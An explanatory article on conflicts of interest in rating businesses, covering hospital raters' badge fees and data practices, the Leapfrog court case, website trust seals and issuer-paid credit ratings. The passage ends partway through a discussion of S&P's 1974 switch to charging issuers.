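# Conflicts of interest in rating businesses: badge fees, consulting, and dependence on the organisations rated

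## What a conflict of interest is in a rating business

A rating business, or rater, grades, ranks, scores or gives awards to organisations it does not run, and publishes the results for users who must choose among them. Patients look up hospitals, investors look up bonds, and applicants look up universities. The rated organisation may be a hospital, a company, a university, a government or a developer of artificial intelligence. Users rely on the results, usually because they lack the data or the skill to judge for themselves.

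A rater has a conflict of interest when it would gain from a result other than the accurate one, whether or not it acts on that incentive. The gain usually comes through a commercial tie, meaning any payment or business relationship between a rated organisation and the rater or its parent company. A conflict can also arise without any payment from a rated organisation, when the rater needs a hospital's data or a company's permission to produce a rating at all. American hospitals are the clearest example because several raters with different sources of income grade the same hospitals.

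### Why users seldom pay

Ratings are expensive to produce but can be copied for almost nothing. For its 2026 awards, the company Healthgrades compared about 4,500 hospitals across more than 30 procedures and conditions, according to its *Empowering Smarter Care Choices* (2026). The result is a list, and anyone who buys a list can share it with everyone else. Each user therefore does best by waiting for somebody else to pay, which economists call the free-rider problem.

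A rater can charge readers a subscription to see its results. PBS NewsHour's *How Good Is Your Hospital?* (2013) reported that the consumer organisation Consumer Reports did this with its hospital ratings and also barred hospitals from using them in marketing. Under this arrangement, the people who read the ratings are the ones who pay for them, but patients who do not subscribe never see them, and the rater gives up the free publicity it would get from hospitals' advertisements.

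Patient demand for hospital ratings is weak. PBS NewsHour cited a Pew Research Center survey in which 14 percent of internet users had consulted online rankings or reviews of hospitals and medical facilities. A person having a heart attack does not compare hospitals, and many other patients go where their doctor sends them.

Unlike a patient, a hospital can use a good grade every day for a year. Healthgrades reports that nearly two-thirds of consumers say they are more likely to choose a hospital with a quality award. Healthgrades sells marketing to hospitals, so it has its own reasons to publicise that figure, and survey answers are weak evidence of what people do. But hospitals only have to believe the figure to value a good grade. A good grade can easily be worth more to the hospital that receives it than a true grade is worth to any single patient, so raters look to hospitals for money.

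### Where the money comes from

Six kinds of income keep raters going.

| Source of income | Who pays | Does payment depend on a favourable result? |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions and data sold to users | Patients, investors, employers, insurers | No |
| Advertising | Any advertiser, sometimes a rated organisation | Not formally, though a rated organisation can withdraw its advertising after a bad grade |
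| Donations and grants | Foundations, members, individuals | No, unless the donor has a stake in a rated organisation |
| Fee for being rated | The rated organisation | Not formally, though the payer can take its business to another rater |
| Fee to advertise the result | The rated organisation | Yes |
| Advice or data sold to the rated | The rated organisation | Not formally, and a poor result may create the demand |

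The first row describes user-pays, in which those who rely on a rating pay for it. The fourth includes issuer-pays, the usual arrangement in credit ratings, in which the borrower pays the agency that rates its debt. Even if an agency charges the same fee for a good grade and a bad one, a borrower who can choose among agencies can engage in ratings shopping, which means seeking several ratings and buying or publishing only the most favourable. Hospitals can do something similar with ratings they never asked for by advertising only the most favourable. KFF Health News' *In Era Of Increased Competition, Hospitals Fret Over Ratings* described Saint Anthony, a Chicago hospital that had an "A" from one rater and three stars out of five from Medicare.

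Only the fifth row, badge licensing, inherently depends on a favourable result. The rater charges a rated organisation for the right to use its award, logo or grade in advertising, at prices that in 2013 ran from $12,500 to the mid-six figures. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Covering hospital ratings?* explains that a hospital can usually announce its award in a press release for free but must pay to use it in marketing. Healthgrades told PBS NewsHour that a hospital "cannot buy an award". Even if that is true, the conflict remains, because the rater can sell licences only to hospitals that win awards, and every additional winner is a possible customer.

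Consulting is harder to classify. A hospital with poor grades has a reason to buy help improving them, so a rater that sells such help could gain by grading harshly, by grading existing clients generously, or by neither. Consulting can also be sold together with licences, as the Association of Health Care Journalists found Healthgrades sometimes did.

Charging the users of ratings mostly avoids conflicts of interest, but it can still pull a rating away from accuracy when the data come from the organisations rated. The Leapfrog Group, a nonprofit that grades hospital safety, relies partly on a voluntary survey of hospitals and sells data to insurers and others. WPTV's *Judge rules Leapfrog Group used unfair tactics in grading hospitals* reported that Patrick Romano, a member of Leapfrog's expert panel, wrote in an email that "the data are not valuable if participation is low". A rater in that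 position gains if organisations that stay out of the survey are worse off. This conflict would therefore push some grades down, although people tend to assume that conflicts of interest inflate them.

### Who funds the main hospital raters

Five American hospital ratings will come up repeatedly.

- U.S. News & World Report, a media company, publishes the annual Best Hospitals rankings, sells advertising as other publishers do, and charges hospitals that want to promote their placing, a practice that PBS NewsHour documented in 2013.
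- Healthgrades names America's 50, 100 and 250 Best Hospitals, belongs to the consumer-health company RVO Health, and sells marketing services to health systems; it too has charged for the use of its awards.
- Leapfrog, which The Leapfrog Group says large employers and other purchasers of health care founded in 2000, gives letter grades from A to F and lives on licences, data sales and contributions.
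- The 100 Top Hospitals list now comes from Premier, a company that sells purchasing, data and advisory services to hospitals, and the trade publication Modern Healthcare prints it.
- Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, gives hospitals one to five stars at public expense, and the money between the two parties runs the other way, from Medicare to the hospitals.

The Premier list has no badge fee. Premier (2026) states that hospitals do not apply for its sister list of cardiovascular hospitals or pay to market the recognition. *Bronson Methodist Hospital Named No. 1 Academic Medical Center in the Nation* (2026), a press release from a winner, Bronson Healthcare, describes the main list as "not a marketing award you can buy". Premier still has a tie to the hospitals on the list, because they are possible customers for its other services. When Truven Health Analytics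 ran the list, one of the company's vice presidents told PBS NewsHour that the list earned no money but gave the company "a lot of visibility".

In answer to a lawsuit, The Leapfrog Group states that hospitals pay for neither its survey nor its grade, that it has never sold consulting on quality improvement, and that hospitals and health plans cannot sit on its board. Its tax return filed under 2025, in a copy hosted by Civic Intelligence, lists $1.94 million in contributions and grants and $6.90 million in revenue from services, out of a total of about $8.85 million. *Florida sues hospital rating group over allegedly misleading safety grades* (Gay, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general alleges in court that badges, sold as licences to advertise Leapfrog's "accolades", are its largest source of revenue. *Florida AG Says Hospital Rating Group Gave Failing Scores Without Data* (Vasquez)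 describes the same complaint as claiming that they bring in "most of its money", and reports licence sales of just over $4 million in fiscal year 2025. If that is the year of the tax return, licences made up about 45 percent of revenue, which could well make them the largest source but is less than half.

Revenue concentration is the share of a rater's income that comes from one payer, and Leapfrog's looks low. The most expensive licence in the complaint costs $29,900 a year, about a third of one percent of Leapfrog's revenue, so one hospital could do little harm by leaving. A chain with fifty hospitals at that price would supply about a sixth of revenue. Low concentration protects a rater from one customer's threats, but the rater still has an interest in keeping hospitals in general buying licences.

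### Conflict, bias, error and fraud

A rating business can have a conflict of interest and still rate accurately, though complaints about ratings confuse conflict with inaccuracy. In an invented example, a rater inspects a town's forty bakeries for hygiene and sells a $500 window sticker to any bakery that scores 90 or more. It has a conflict of interest from the first day, because each bakery that passes is a possible sale. But it set the passing score before it saw any results, an outside laboratory counts the bacteria, and the city gets the same grades when it repeats the counts.

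Suppose a swab lands on the one dirty tray in a clean kitchen, and the bakery loses its sticker. The next month, another bakery keeps its sticker by luck. Both are examples of random error, which makes some ratings too low and others too high, and shrinks as the rater takes more swabs. Bias is a systematic departure from accuracy. If the bakeries that buy stickers score three points above the city's figures on average, perhaps because inspectors who know them swab the cleaner corners, the ratings are biased even if nobody intended it. More swabs from the same corners will not help. Fraud requires intent, as when an inspector writes down 92 knowing that the count supports 70.

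A conflict of interest may cause bias but does not prove it. Proving bias takes something like the city's repeat count, which hospital ratings rarely have. Hospital raters do often disagree. Badr, Nahle and Rahman (2024), in *Hospital rating organizations' quality and patient safety scores*, compared four national raters, including Medicare's, and found discordant results. According to KFF Health News' *Looking For D.C.'s Best Hospitals?*, one Washington hospital had the city's highest safety score from Consumer Reports and a "D" from Leapfrog. The same article cited a Commonwealth Fund study in which only 46 percent of the hospitals that Thomson Reuters ranked as top performers in 2008 had also won in 2007. Random error, a revised formula or a real change in the hospitals could produce that much turnover, and neither the turnover nor the disagreement between raters shows that money influenced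 a grade.

The definition also applies to critics of rating businesses. When researchers published an unflattering assessment of the hospital raters, Leapfrog's chief executive, Leah Binder, objected that most of the researchers worked for health systems with "a history of feuding" with the raters, PatientEngagementHIT reported. Her concern about their interests was reasonable, but their findings could still be right.

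### Where a rater can yield without changing a score

A conflict of interest can affect ratings through routine decisions, which are much less noticeable than raising a score in exchange for payment. A rater has to decide what to measure, how to weight it, where to set the cut-offs, how many award categories to create, how to handle missing data, and what to publish and when. Each decision has several defensible answers, so a rater can easily choose the profitable one in good faith, and an outsider would struggle to show that it acted in bad faith.

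A rater first has to choose what to measure. In 2013, Consumer Reports counted patients who had to return to hospital and Leapfrog did not, while only U.S. News surveyed doctors about the best places for certain specialties, according to KFF Health News. A hospital with a famous name and many readmissions would prefer the Leapfrog or U.S. News formula to that of Consumer Reports. The weight given to each measure also matters. U.S. News & World Report (2026) raised the weight on patients' outcomes, such as survival and complications, in its latest edition. This helps some hospitals and hurts others, though nothing inside them has changed.

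Cut-offs determine how many organisations receive a top grade. WUSF's *Florida hospitals surge to seventh nationally in Leapfrog's spring safety grades* (2026) reports that 81 of 191 Florida hospitals received an "A" in the spring 2026 round. A slightly higher cut-off would have reduced that number without changing any hospital's underlying score.

New award categories have the same effect with less risk of complaint, since nobody loses a prize. By 2013 more than 1,600 American hospitals, a third of the total, had won at least one distinction in a single year, as had 21 of 24 in the Fort Lauderdale area, according to an analysis in PBS NewsHour. KFF Health News linked this to licence fees and thought it "no surprise" that raters kept finding more ways to rank. It inferred this from the incentive, and the record since is mixed. U.S. News added four regional specialty rankings in August 2026,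 giving the plausible reason that most patients choose a hospital near home. But it named 505 regional winners that year, against 738 hospitals with national or regional honours in 2013. The two counts cover different categories, so the comparison is weak evidence, but it gives little reason to think that the number of winners always rises.

A rater has the most discretion when data are missing. Imputation means filling in a missing measurement with an assumed value, and no assumed value is neutral. Until 2024, when a hospital skipped Leapfrog's survey and Leapfrog had no recent score to use, it gave the hospital the average score of similar hospitals on three measures. This overstates the score of a hospital that is worse than similar ones. From autumn 2024 Leapfrog instead assigned the lowest score that any participating hospital had received on each of four measures. It also dropped some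 other survey measures for these hospitals, which raised the weight of the four from 24 to 31 percent of the grade. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2026) heard testimony that no participating hospital had scored so low on all four. It accepted that the old method had posed an "understandable issue" but found the new one unfair and deceptive. Leapfrog has appealed, and the last brief is due on 18 December 2026 under the schedule in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit's *Good Samaritan Medical Center, Inc., et al v. Leapfrog Group* (2026).

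The timing of the data behind a rating is less conspicuous. Healthgrades' 2026 awards use Medicare records from 2022 to 2024, so a hospital that deteriorated in 2025 can advertise an award through 2026 based on its earlier results. Leapfrog's 2024 change also reduced how long an old survey score could replace a missing one, from four rounds of grades to two on most of the affected measures, so a hospital that had recently left the survey lost that protection sooner.

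The last decision is what to publish. A list of only the top 250 hospitals spares the rest the embarrassment that a full set of grades would cause some of them, because readers can't tell the 251st hospital from the worst in the country. WUSF reported that Leapfrog stopped grading non-participating hospitals after the court's ruling and now lists about 450 hospitals as "Grade Not Assigned", although the order covered only five of them.

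Leapfrog responds to such suspicions by saying that it publishes all its data and calculations, which would make it "virtually impossible" to bias a rating for or against any one facility. This is a good defence against the charge of favouring a single hospital, because an outsider can redo the calculation and catch a rating that does not follow from the formula. But an outsider cannot tell from the calculation why the rater chose that formula, and a formula can favour a whole class of hospitals, such as those that answer the survey, while treating every hospital within the class alike.

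## Fees hospitals pay to advertise their awards

In badge licensing, the rater grades a hospital without being asked, then offers to sell it a licence to advertise the result. Whether this distorts ratings depends a good deal on the terms of the sale, which few patients see.

### From the grade to the billboard

Leapfrog grades nearly 3,000 general hospitals twice a year on up to 22 measures of safety, according to The Leapfrog Group's *How Safe is Your Hospital?*, a page from around autumn 2024. Each hospital sees its grade before the public does. In 2017, executives at Saint Anthony in Chicago learned from a preview that their grade had fallen to a "C" after two years of "A"s, as KFF Health News reported. Leapfrog gave hospitals two weeks to dispute their data and maintained that Saint Anthony had missed the deadline. The hospital sued, and Leapfrog published no grade for it that autumn.

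The Leapfrog Group gives "A" hospitals a free press release template, and an outside agency sells them licences to use the "A" logo in marketing. The Lown Institute, a think tank that grades hospitals on social responsibility, also licenses badges. Its page for winners, *The 2026-27 Lown Hospitals Index*, lists five reasons to publicise a good grade, including recruiting staff and impressing donors. These benefits help explain why hospitals pay for badges even though so few patients look up ratings. Saint Anthony's chief quality officer told KFF Health News that two much larger teaching hospitals had offered to send it their specialists because of its "A" grades.

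If the hospital accepts, it signs a contract. The U.S. News contract runs for a year, according to Ragan's *Should hospitals pay to promote a U.S. News & World Report award?*. The most detailed public terms are in the advertising guidelines that Healthgrades (2017) issued to its licensees. Healthgrades had to approve every promotional use of its ratings in advance, even on the hospital's own website or in an internal publication. The year of the award had to be printed as large as the headline. A hospital could not use an award for prostate surgery to promote its heart surgeons, or call itself "safer" because it had a patient safety award. It could write that it had "achieved" or "received" an award, but not that it had "won" or "earned" one. Healthgrades could change these rules without the hospital's consent.

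The guidelines also barred a hospital from publishing the Healthgrades ratings of competing hospitals. A hospital could advertise its own five stars for hip replacement but not a competitor's one star, even though patients would most want that comparison. *Leapfrog's 'License Fees' for Promoting Hospital Scores Rankle* (Clark, 2012) reported that Leapfrog's licence did not cover other hospitals' scores either. Healthgrades did let a hospital list its awards from other raters beside those from Healthgrades, in alphabetical order. Healthgrades could defend the ban on publishing competitors' ratings as a guard against misleading attack advertisements, but the ban also spares it from offending hospitals that might become customers.

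A hospital does not need to win an award again to renew its licence. Healthgrades let hospitals advertise an award for three years, counting the year of the award. A hospital that received a cardiac award in 2016 and 2017 but not in 2018 could go on advertising the old awards for another two years, presumably for as long as it paid. In bariatric surgery, a hospital with awards for 2015 and 2017 could also advertise itself as a recipient for 2016, apparently because Healthgrades had issued no award for that year.

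Other rules must have reduced Healthgrades' sales. If a hospital had five stars for stroke deaths in hospital but one star once deaths over the next 30 days were included, it could not advertise the five stars and was ineligible for the related specialty award.

### What hospitals have paid

Prices are hard to find. In 2014 a U.S. News spokeswoman told the Association of Health Care Journalists that the company's fees were proprietary, and Evan Marks, a vice president of Healthgrades, would agree only that its fees came to "a lot". The University of Kansas Hospital paid to use the U.S. News logo but would not give the amount because of its contract, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Hospitals pay to use U.S. News 'Best Hospitals' logo*. Tony Leys, who wrote the journalists' association's article, asked the University of Iowa's hospitals, which answered quickly because the money was public,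 that they had paid U.S. News $172,125 over five years.

In a letter written while he was investigating U.S. News, San Francisco's city attorney cited another fee of $42,000, paid by Children's Mercy, a hospital in the Kansas City area (Chiu, 2023, *Concerns with U.S. News & World Report Hospital Rankings*). Most of the known figures are more than a decade old.

| Date | Hospital | Rater | Price | Reported by |
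|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | A Des Moines hospital system | Healthgrades | $10,000–15,000 a year | Association of Health Care Journalists |
| 2012 | Any with 300 beds or fewer | Leapfrog | $5,000 | Clark |
| 2012 | Any with more than 300 beds | Leapfrog | $12,500 | Clark |
| 2013 | NYU Langone, New York | Healthgrades | $145,000 (quoted) | PBS NewsHour |
| 2013 | NYU Langone, New York | U.S. News | About $50,000 (quoted) | PBS NewsHour |
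| 2013 | NYU Langone, New York | Leapfrog | $12,500 (quoted) | PBS NewsHour |
| 2013 | MedStar, ten hospitals in Washington and Maryland | U.S. News | $70,000 | KFF Health News |
| 2013 | University of Iowa, two hospitals | U.S. News | $39,375 a year | Association of Health Care Journalists |
| 2014 | Children's Mercy | U.S. News | $42,000 a year | Chiu |
| 2017 | Any, depending on size | Leapfrog | $5,500–17,600 | KFF Health News |
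| 2026 | Any | Leapfrog | $6,700–29,900 a year (alleged) | Gay |

The prices quoted to NYU Langone are the most useful for comparison because they were given to one hospital at one time. Healthgrades quoted nearly twelve times as much as Leapfrog, and NYU Langone declined to pay that even to put the logo on its website. MedStar seems to have got a much better price. Its $70,000 comes to $7,000 for each of its ten hospitals, though perhaps not all ten had awards to advertise.

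Only Leapfrog's prices can be compared across many years. Its highest price has more than doubled since 2012 and its lowest has risen by about a third, though a licence may now cover more than it did then. The latest prices come from Florida's complaint against Leapfrog. They also seem to be the only public prices from 2025 or 2026, so U.S. News and Healthgrades could now be charging far more or far less than they did in 2013.

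The share of a rater's revenue that comes from badges matters more than the price of any one badge. Chiu, citing the Washington Post, put "best of" badges at 15 percent of U.S. News's revenue in 2013. U.S. News also ranks colleges, so hospitals probably supplied only part of that. A company can survive losing 15 percent of its revenue, but Leapfrog, which may get around 45 percent of its revenue from licences, would find it much harder to survive without them.

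### Why a rater might give too many awards

Critics often suspect that hospitals buy good grades. There is a better argument, which does not require anyone to sell a grade:

1. Only winners pay.
2. A rater's income rises with the number of winners and the prestige of winning.
3. The rater controls the cut-offs and the award categories, and so the number of winners.
4. Therefore the rater gains from giving more awards.

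Nearly all the hospitals that pay these fees are award winners. Healthgrades licenses a claim only to a hospital that qualifies for it, and a hospital with a "C" has nothing to advertise. Healthgrades' reply that a hospital cannot buy an award supports the premise that only winners pay.

U.S. News & World Report makes a broader promise in its *2025-2026 Best Hospitals Specialty Rankings Methodology* (2025), where Ben Harder, its chief of health analysis, writes that a hospital's purchase of a badge or an advertisement does not affect "whether or how that institution is ranked", now or later. If he is right, paying does not improve a hospital's ranking. But a rater could keep that promise and still create more awards than it would if badges were free.

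Many winners never pay. Advocate Christ Medical Center in Illinois received praise from five raters in 2012 but bought no licences to advertise it. A vice president told PBS NewsHour that the raters' search for revenue made the hospital "a little bit uneasy". UnityPoint, a hospital system in Des Moines, decided that its Healthgrades licence was not worth the money.

At the prices in Florida's complaint, Leapfrog's figure of $4 million in sales amounts to between 130 and 600 licences. In spring 2025, 908 hospitals got an "A", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Leapfrog Group releases Hospital Safety Grades, defying Tenet Healthcare legal threat*. If Leapfrog gives no large discounts and nearly all the sales were for "A" grades, roughly a seventh to two-thirds of those hospitals bought a licence.

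An invented example shows how a rater's income can rise when it gives more awards. Suppose there are 4,000 hospitals, every winner buys a licence, and the fee is $100,000 × (1 − *s*), where *s* is the share of hospitals that win. The fee falls as *s* rises because a badge that every hospital has is worth nothing. If 10 percent of hospitals win, 400 of them pay $90,000 each, and the rater collects $36 million. If the rater gives awards to 50 percent instead, without changing any hospital's score, 2,000 pay $50,000 each, and its income nearly triples to $100 million.

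The rater's income in this example is $400 million × *s*(1 − *s*), which is highest when half of the hospitals win. With 400 winners, adding one more brings in about $90,000 but lowers the fee for each of the other 400 by $25, a loss of $10,000, so the rater gains about $80,000. At 2,000 winners, the gain and the loss are both about $50,000, and each award beyond that reduces income. A rater that gave its badge to 90 percent of hospitals would earn $36 million, the same as with 400 winners.

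The result depends on how quickly a badge loses its appeal as more hospitals win it. If the fee were $100,000 × (1 − *s*)⁹, where *s* is the share of hospitals that win, income would be highest when 10 percent of hospitals win, at about $15.5 million, and awards to half of them would bring in less than $400,000. A rater trying to maximise its income would then keep its awards scarce. The critics' argument therefore holds only if the rater currently gives fewer awards than would maximise its income, a premise they rarely state.

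Hospitals seem to value awards that few others hold. KFF Health News reported that in 2013 Sibley, a Washington hospital, announced on its home page in bold, underlined type that it was the only hospital in the city with an "A" from Leapfrog. Healthgrades let a licensee advertise that it was the only recipient in its state, if Healthgrades approved the claim first. At about that time, a columnist for the trade publication HealthLeaders complained that so many organisations were ranking hospitals that a high rank was losing its value to the public. If she was right, a rater's new awards reduce the value of all raters' badges, and that rater bears only part of the loss. Competing raters would then give more awards in total than a single rater would.

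A rater can also create more winners without making any one award look common. In the first example, a single award to 20 percent of hospitals would bring in $64 million. Two awards, each to a different 10 percent and each as impressive as the original, would bring in $72 million. Healthgrades' 2017 list was rather like this, with 19 specialty awards, generally for the top 10 percent, hospital-wide awards for the top 1, 2 and 5 percent, and five-star ratings for 39 procedures and conditions. A large hospital had dozens of chances to get an award that sounded exclusive.

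Raters have a legitimate reason to offer many categories. Avery Comarow, then the editor of the U.S. News health rankings, argued that a hospital that is good at delivering babies may be a poor choice for delicate cancer surgery. A single overall grade would hide that difference from patients. But the categories that patients need may also be the ones that sell badges, so it is impossible to tell from the number of categories alone why a rater created them.

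Raters control their cut-offs and categories, but within limits. Clark reported that, according to Leapfrog's chief executive, Leah Binder, a panel of nine outside experts had chosen the measures behind the grade. Healthgrades defines many of its awards as a fixed percentage of hospitals, so it cannot add winners without changing the definition, but it can give them a better title. In 2017 a hospital in the top 5 percent was a "Distinguished Hospital" and could not use the word "best" unless it also made the list of 50 or 100. Healthgrades now names America's 250 Best Hospitals, about the same share of the 4,500 it compares, so this may be the old award renamed.

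Leapfrog's reply that it publishes its methods is partly persuasive here, because anyone can count the winners each year and see whether a cut-off has moved. In its 2024–25 edition, U.S. News recognised about one in ten of nearly 5,000 hospitals, including 466 regional winners, according to Chief Healthcare Executive's *U.S. News unveils Best Hospitals list of 2024-25*. Advisory Board (2025) reported that 13 percent of more than 4,400 hospitals, or about 570, earned the designation a year later. The number had risen but was still below the 738 of 2013.

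Leapfrog gave 917 "A" grades in spring 2026, according to a news digest, ASCP's *The Leapfrog Group Releases Spring 2026 Hospital Safety Grades* (2026), only nine more than the 908 it gave a year earlier. The share of graded hospitals with an "A" rose from 32 to 39 percent, mainly because Leapfrog had stopped grading about 450 hospitals that skipped its survey. With those hospitals included, the share would be about 33 percent. The grades have become a little more generous since 2012, when half of hospitals got a "C" or worse. About 43 percent did in spring 2025, though some of that change may be a real improvement in safety.

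Healthgrades' *Celebrating Excellence* (2024) and *Recognizing Outstanding Care* (2025) each announced awards in 16 specialties. The 2017 list had 19, but three were for women's care, so the total may not have changed if Healthgrades now announces those separately. Healthgrades has since added state rankings and outpatient awards.

Nobody knows how many awards these raters would give if badges earned them nothing, and showing that the fees bias them would require that comparison. Raters may already give so many badges that another would devalue the rest.

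### Raters that do not charge for badges

Consumer Reports removed the incentive by barring hospitals from using its ratings in advertisements. John Santa, who directed its health ratings, spoke of the rule with some pride at a 2014 conference. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists, Marks, of Healthgrades, pointed out afterwards that readers had to pay $30 to see Consumer Reports' ratings, while his company's were free.

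Marks had a point, since somebody has to pay for the work. Healthgrades' ratings are free to readers, but hospitals pay for badges with money that comes largely from patients, insurers and taxpayers. The Consumer Reports rule also kept hospitals from advertising only their good scores, and subscribers could see the bad ones.

Some raters do not charge for their badges. In 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, charged nothing to the hospitals on its list of top performers. WebMD Ignite offers free badge licences for its 2025–2026 *WebMD Choice Awards*. The company sells marketing services to health care organisations, so the free badges may be a way of finding customers. This is also a conflict of interest, although hospitals do not have to pay to mention their awards.

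Free badges make one common defence of the fees look weak. Leapfrog said it charged only to make sure that hospitals did not misuse or misreport their scores, according to HealthLeaders, but a free contract could do the same. Binder told Clark that licences for commercial use are normal in every industry, and that anyone who sold unauthorised Obama or Romney campaign caps would soon get a bill from the campaign's lawyers. That is a good reason to think Leapfrog is entitled to charge, but it does not address the conflict of interest, because neither campaign claimed to judge cap makers impartially.

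Binder also told Clark that Leapfrog had considered banning commercial use of its scores. Leapfrog decided against a ban because it wanted hospitals to compete on safety, and advertising helps them do that. This is the best argument for letting hospitals advertise with badges, since an award that nobody hears about gives them little reason to improve. But it doesn't justify charging a fee, because hospitals could advertise just as well with a free badge.

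Raters also point out that hospitals can announce an award in a press release without paying, so the fee keeps no award secret. But a press release about a Healthgrades award could not carry the company's logo. Marks explained that the fee is for putting the company's brand on a bus, a billboard or the back of a magazine, where patients who would never read a press release might see it.

### Evidence from website trust seals

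No published study seems to have compared hospitals' badge payments with their scores. One obstacle is secrecy about payments. Another is that a link between the two would not show that payments influence scores. Only hospitals with good grades have anything to advertise, so hospitals that buy badges would have better grades even if the rater were honest. In *Leapfrog Group sends cease-and-desist letter to five South Florida hospitals*, Mayer (2025) reported an allegation by five Florida hospitals that sued Leapfrog in 2025. They said its highest-rated hospitals were paying members, which Leapfrog disputed. So far as the payments are for badges, such a pattern would not be evidence of bias.

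A more informative study would look at last year's winners that scored close to this year's cut-off. If those that bought a badge score just above the cut-off more often than similar hospitals that did not, the rater may be favouring its customers. This would not be conclusive, because hospitals that buy badges may also work harder to keep them. Researchers could start with records from public hospitals, like those Leys obtained in Iowa.

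The nearest case that anyone has measured is the market for website trust seals in the 2000s. TRUSTe charged websites up to $7,999 a year, and BBBOnLine up to $7,000, for a seal meant to reassure visitors about privacy. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether sites with a seal were safer than sites without one.

Edelman looked at about half a million of the most popular websites. He judged their safety using data from SiteAdvisor, whose software entered a new email address in each site's sign-up form and counted the junk mail that arrived. The software also downloaded the programs that sites offered, installed them on a virtual computer, and scanned for spyware. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

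Of the 924 sites with TRUSTe's seal, 50 (5.4 percent) were untrustworthy by this standard, compared with 2.5 percent of sites without the seal. The seal was therefore a reason to trust a site less. The gap remained when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type of web address, and when he compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail the tests.

Edelman's condition for a useful seal comes from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence. A seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if

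P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy),

that is, only if a trustworthy site is more likely to have the seal than an untrustworthy one. In Edelman's data, about 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with about 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy ones.

His explanation is adverse selection, in which the worst candidates are the most eager to accept an offer. Dubious sites had much to gain from looking respectable, and TRUSTe relied mostly on what applicants told it about themselves. It also earned a fee when it certified a site and nothing when it refused. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

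The problem seems to have grown. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4 percent of its 1,554 members in January 2006, though Edelman had to judge the early members by their later behaviour. He suggests that reputable early members gave the seal a good name, which worse sites then exploited because users were slow to notice the change.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings of an early version of the study, replying that 12 percent of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. Both claims could be true even if TRUSTe's members were worse than average, provided the applicants were bad enough to begin with. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor looked for junk mail and spyware, while TRUSTe's rules were mainly about privacy policies. Edelman accepts that the tests and the rules do not match exactly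 but argues that users treated the seal as a general sign of good business practices.

BBBOnLine also took money from the sites it certified, yet only 3 of its 287 sites were untrustworthy, about 1 percent. Three failures are too few to support a firm conclusion. The difference from uncertified sites was not statistically significant, and among sites with forms or downloads the estimate favoured the uncertified ones. Edelman thinks BBBOnLine did better because it checked applicants more closely. If so, how a certifier checks applicants can matter more than who pays it. But careful checking was bad for business. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 of these certificates, had a backlog of applications, and later closed the programme to new applicants.

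Edelman's explanation depends on websites having to apply for seals, which let untrustworthy sites seek them out. Healthgrades rates hospitals from Medicare records whether or not they want a rating, so a bad hospital cannot win an award by seeking one. Selection could still occur among the winners, because they choose whether to buy a badge. A famous hospital may feel that it does not need one, while a little-known hospital may be happy to pay. The badges that patients see in advertisements would then come from a less distinguished group than the full list of winners.

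## Credit ratings paid for by the issuer

Credit rating agencies offer better evidence than hospital raters on what happens when the rated organisation pays, because Moody's and S&P switched at known dates from charging investors to charging borrowers, and a borrower's failure to repay becomes publicly known. An agency grades a bond by how likely the borrower, called the issuer, is to repay it. The safest bonds get AAA, followed by AA, A and BBB, and anything lower counts as speculative. Investors demand more interest on a bond with a lower grade, so a better grade saves the issuer money.

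### From selling books to charging borrowers

Credit ratings began in 1909, when John Moody published a book that graded most of the listed American railroad bonds. His grades had no legal force and drew largely on public information. Yet *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2023) found that when he graded a bond lower than its market price implied, investors began to demand a higher return on it.

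Moody's started charging issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. Economists have not settled why. The usual explanation is that photocopiers let many investors share a manual that only one of them had bought, which made the free-rider problem much worse. Another is that the collapse of the railroad Penn Central in 1970 frightened investors, so other borrowers became willing to pay for ratings to reassure them. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) created an official category of recognised agencies, which protected them from new competitors. Mergers reduced the group to three before the SEC admitted another in 2003, according to *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010).

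An issuer today asks an agency, and often more than one, for a rating. The analysts study the issuer's finances, sometimes including unpublished figures, and propose a grade. Bolton and colleagues explain that the issuer typically pays only if the agency issues the rating, and that an issuer that dislikes the proposed grade can try another agency. Once the rating is issued, the issuer also pays an annual fee for as long as the bond is outstanding. The agencies have list prices but may renegotiate them with regular customers, to whom they also sell advice.

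Issuers had even more room to negotiate over collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which caused much of the damage in the financial crisis of 2007–2009. A CDO pools loans or bonds and sells claims on the pool in layers called tranches. Holders of the AAA tranche are paid first, so they lose money only if the pool does very badly. Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, describe how a CDO got its ratings. The underwriter, usually the bank that designed the deal, could run the agency's own software for free to see what grades a design would probably get. It then sent an outline to a business manager at the agency, who forwarded it to an analytical manager, and their two groups decided whether to take the job. The analysts and the underwriter could negotiate the assumptions. If they couldn't agree, the underwriter could pay a small fee to break the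 contract and go to another agency. The prospectus typically made the sale conditional on minimum grades from particular agencies, so the underwriter had to redesign a deal that missed them.

### S&P's switch in 1974

For four years Moody's charged issuers while S&P still charged investors. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses this period to test whether the source of payment changes the rating, comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. A stronger economy or a general loosening of standards should raise both agencies' ratings, so a change in the gap between them needs another explanation.

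S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before S&P began charging issuers, then rose until the two no longer differed. In a summary of the work, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) put the average rise at about 20 percent of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. The rise cut the issuer's interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point and saved about $51,000 a year in 1974, which implies a typical bond issue of about $51 million.

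S&P raised its ratings only on bonds where it could probably charge a higher fee, or where the issuer had more to gain from a better grade. This is the strongest evidence in the study that money explains the change, since a general loosening of S&P's standards would have raised the ratings of other bonds too.

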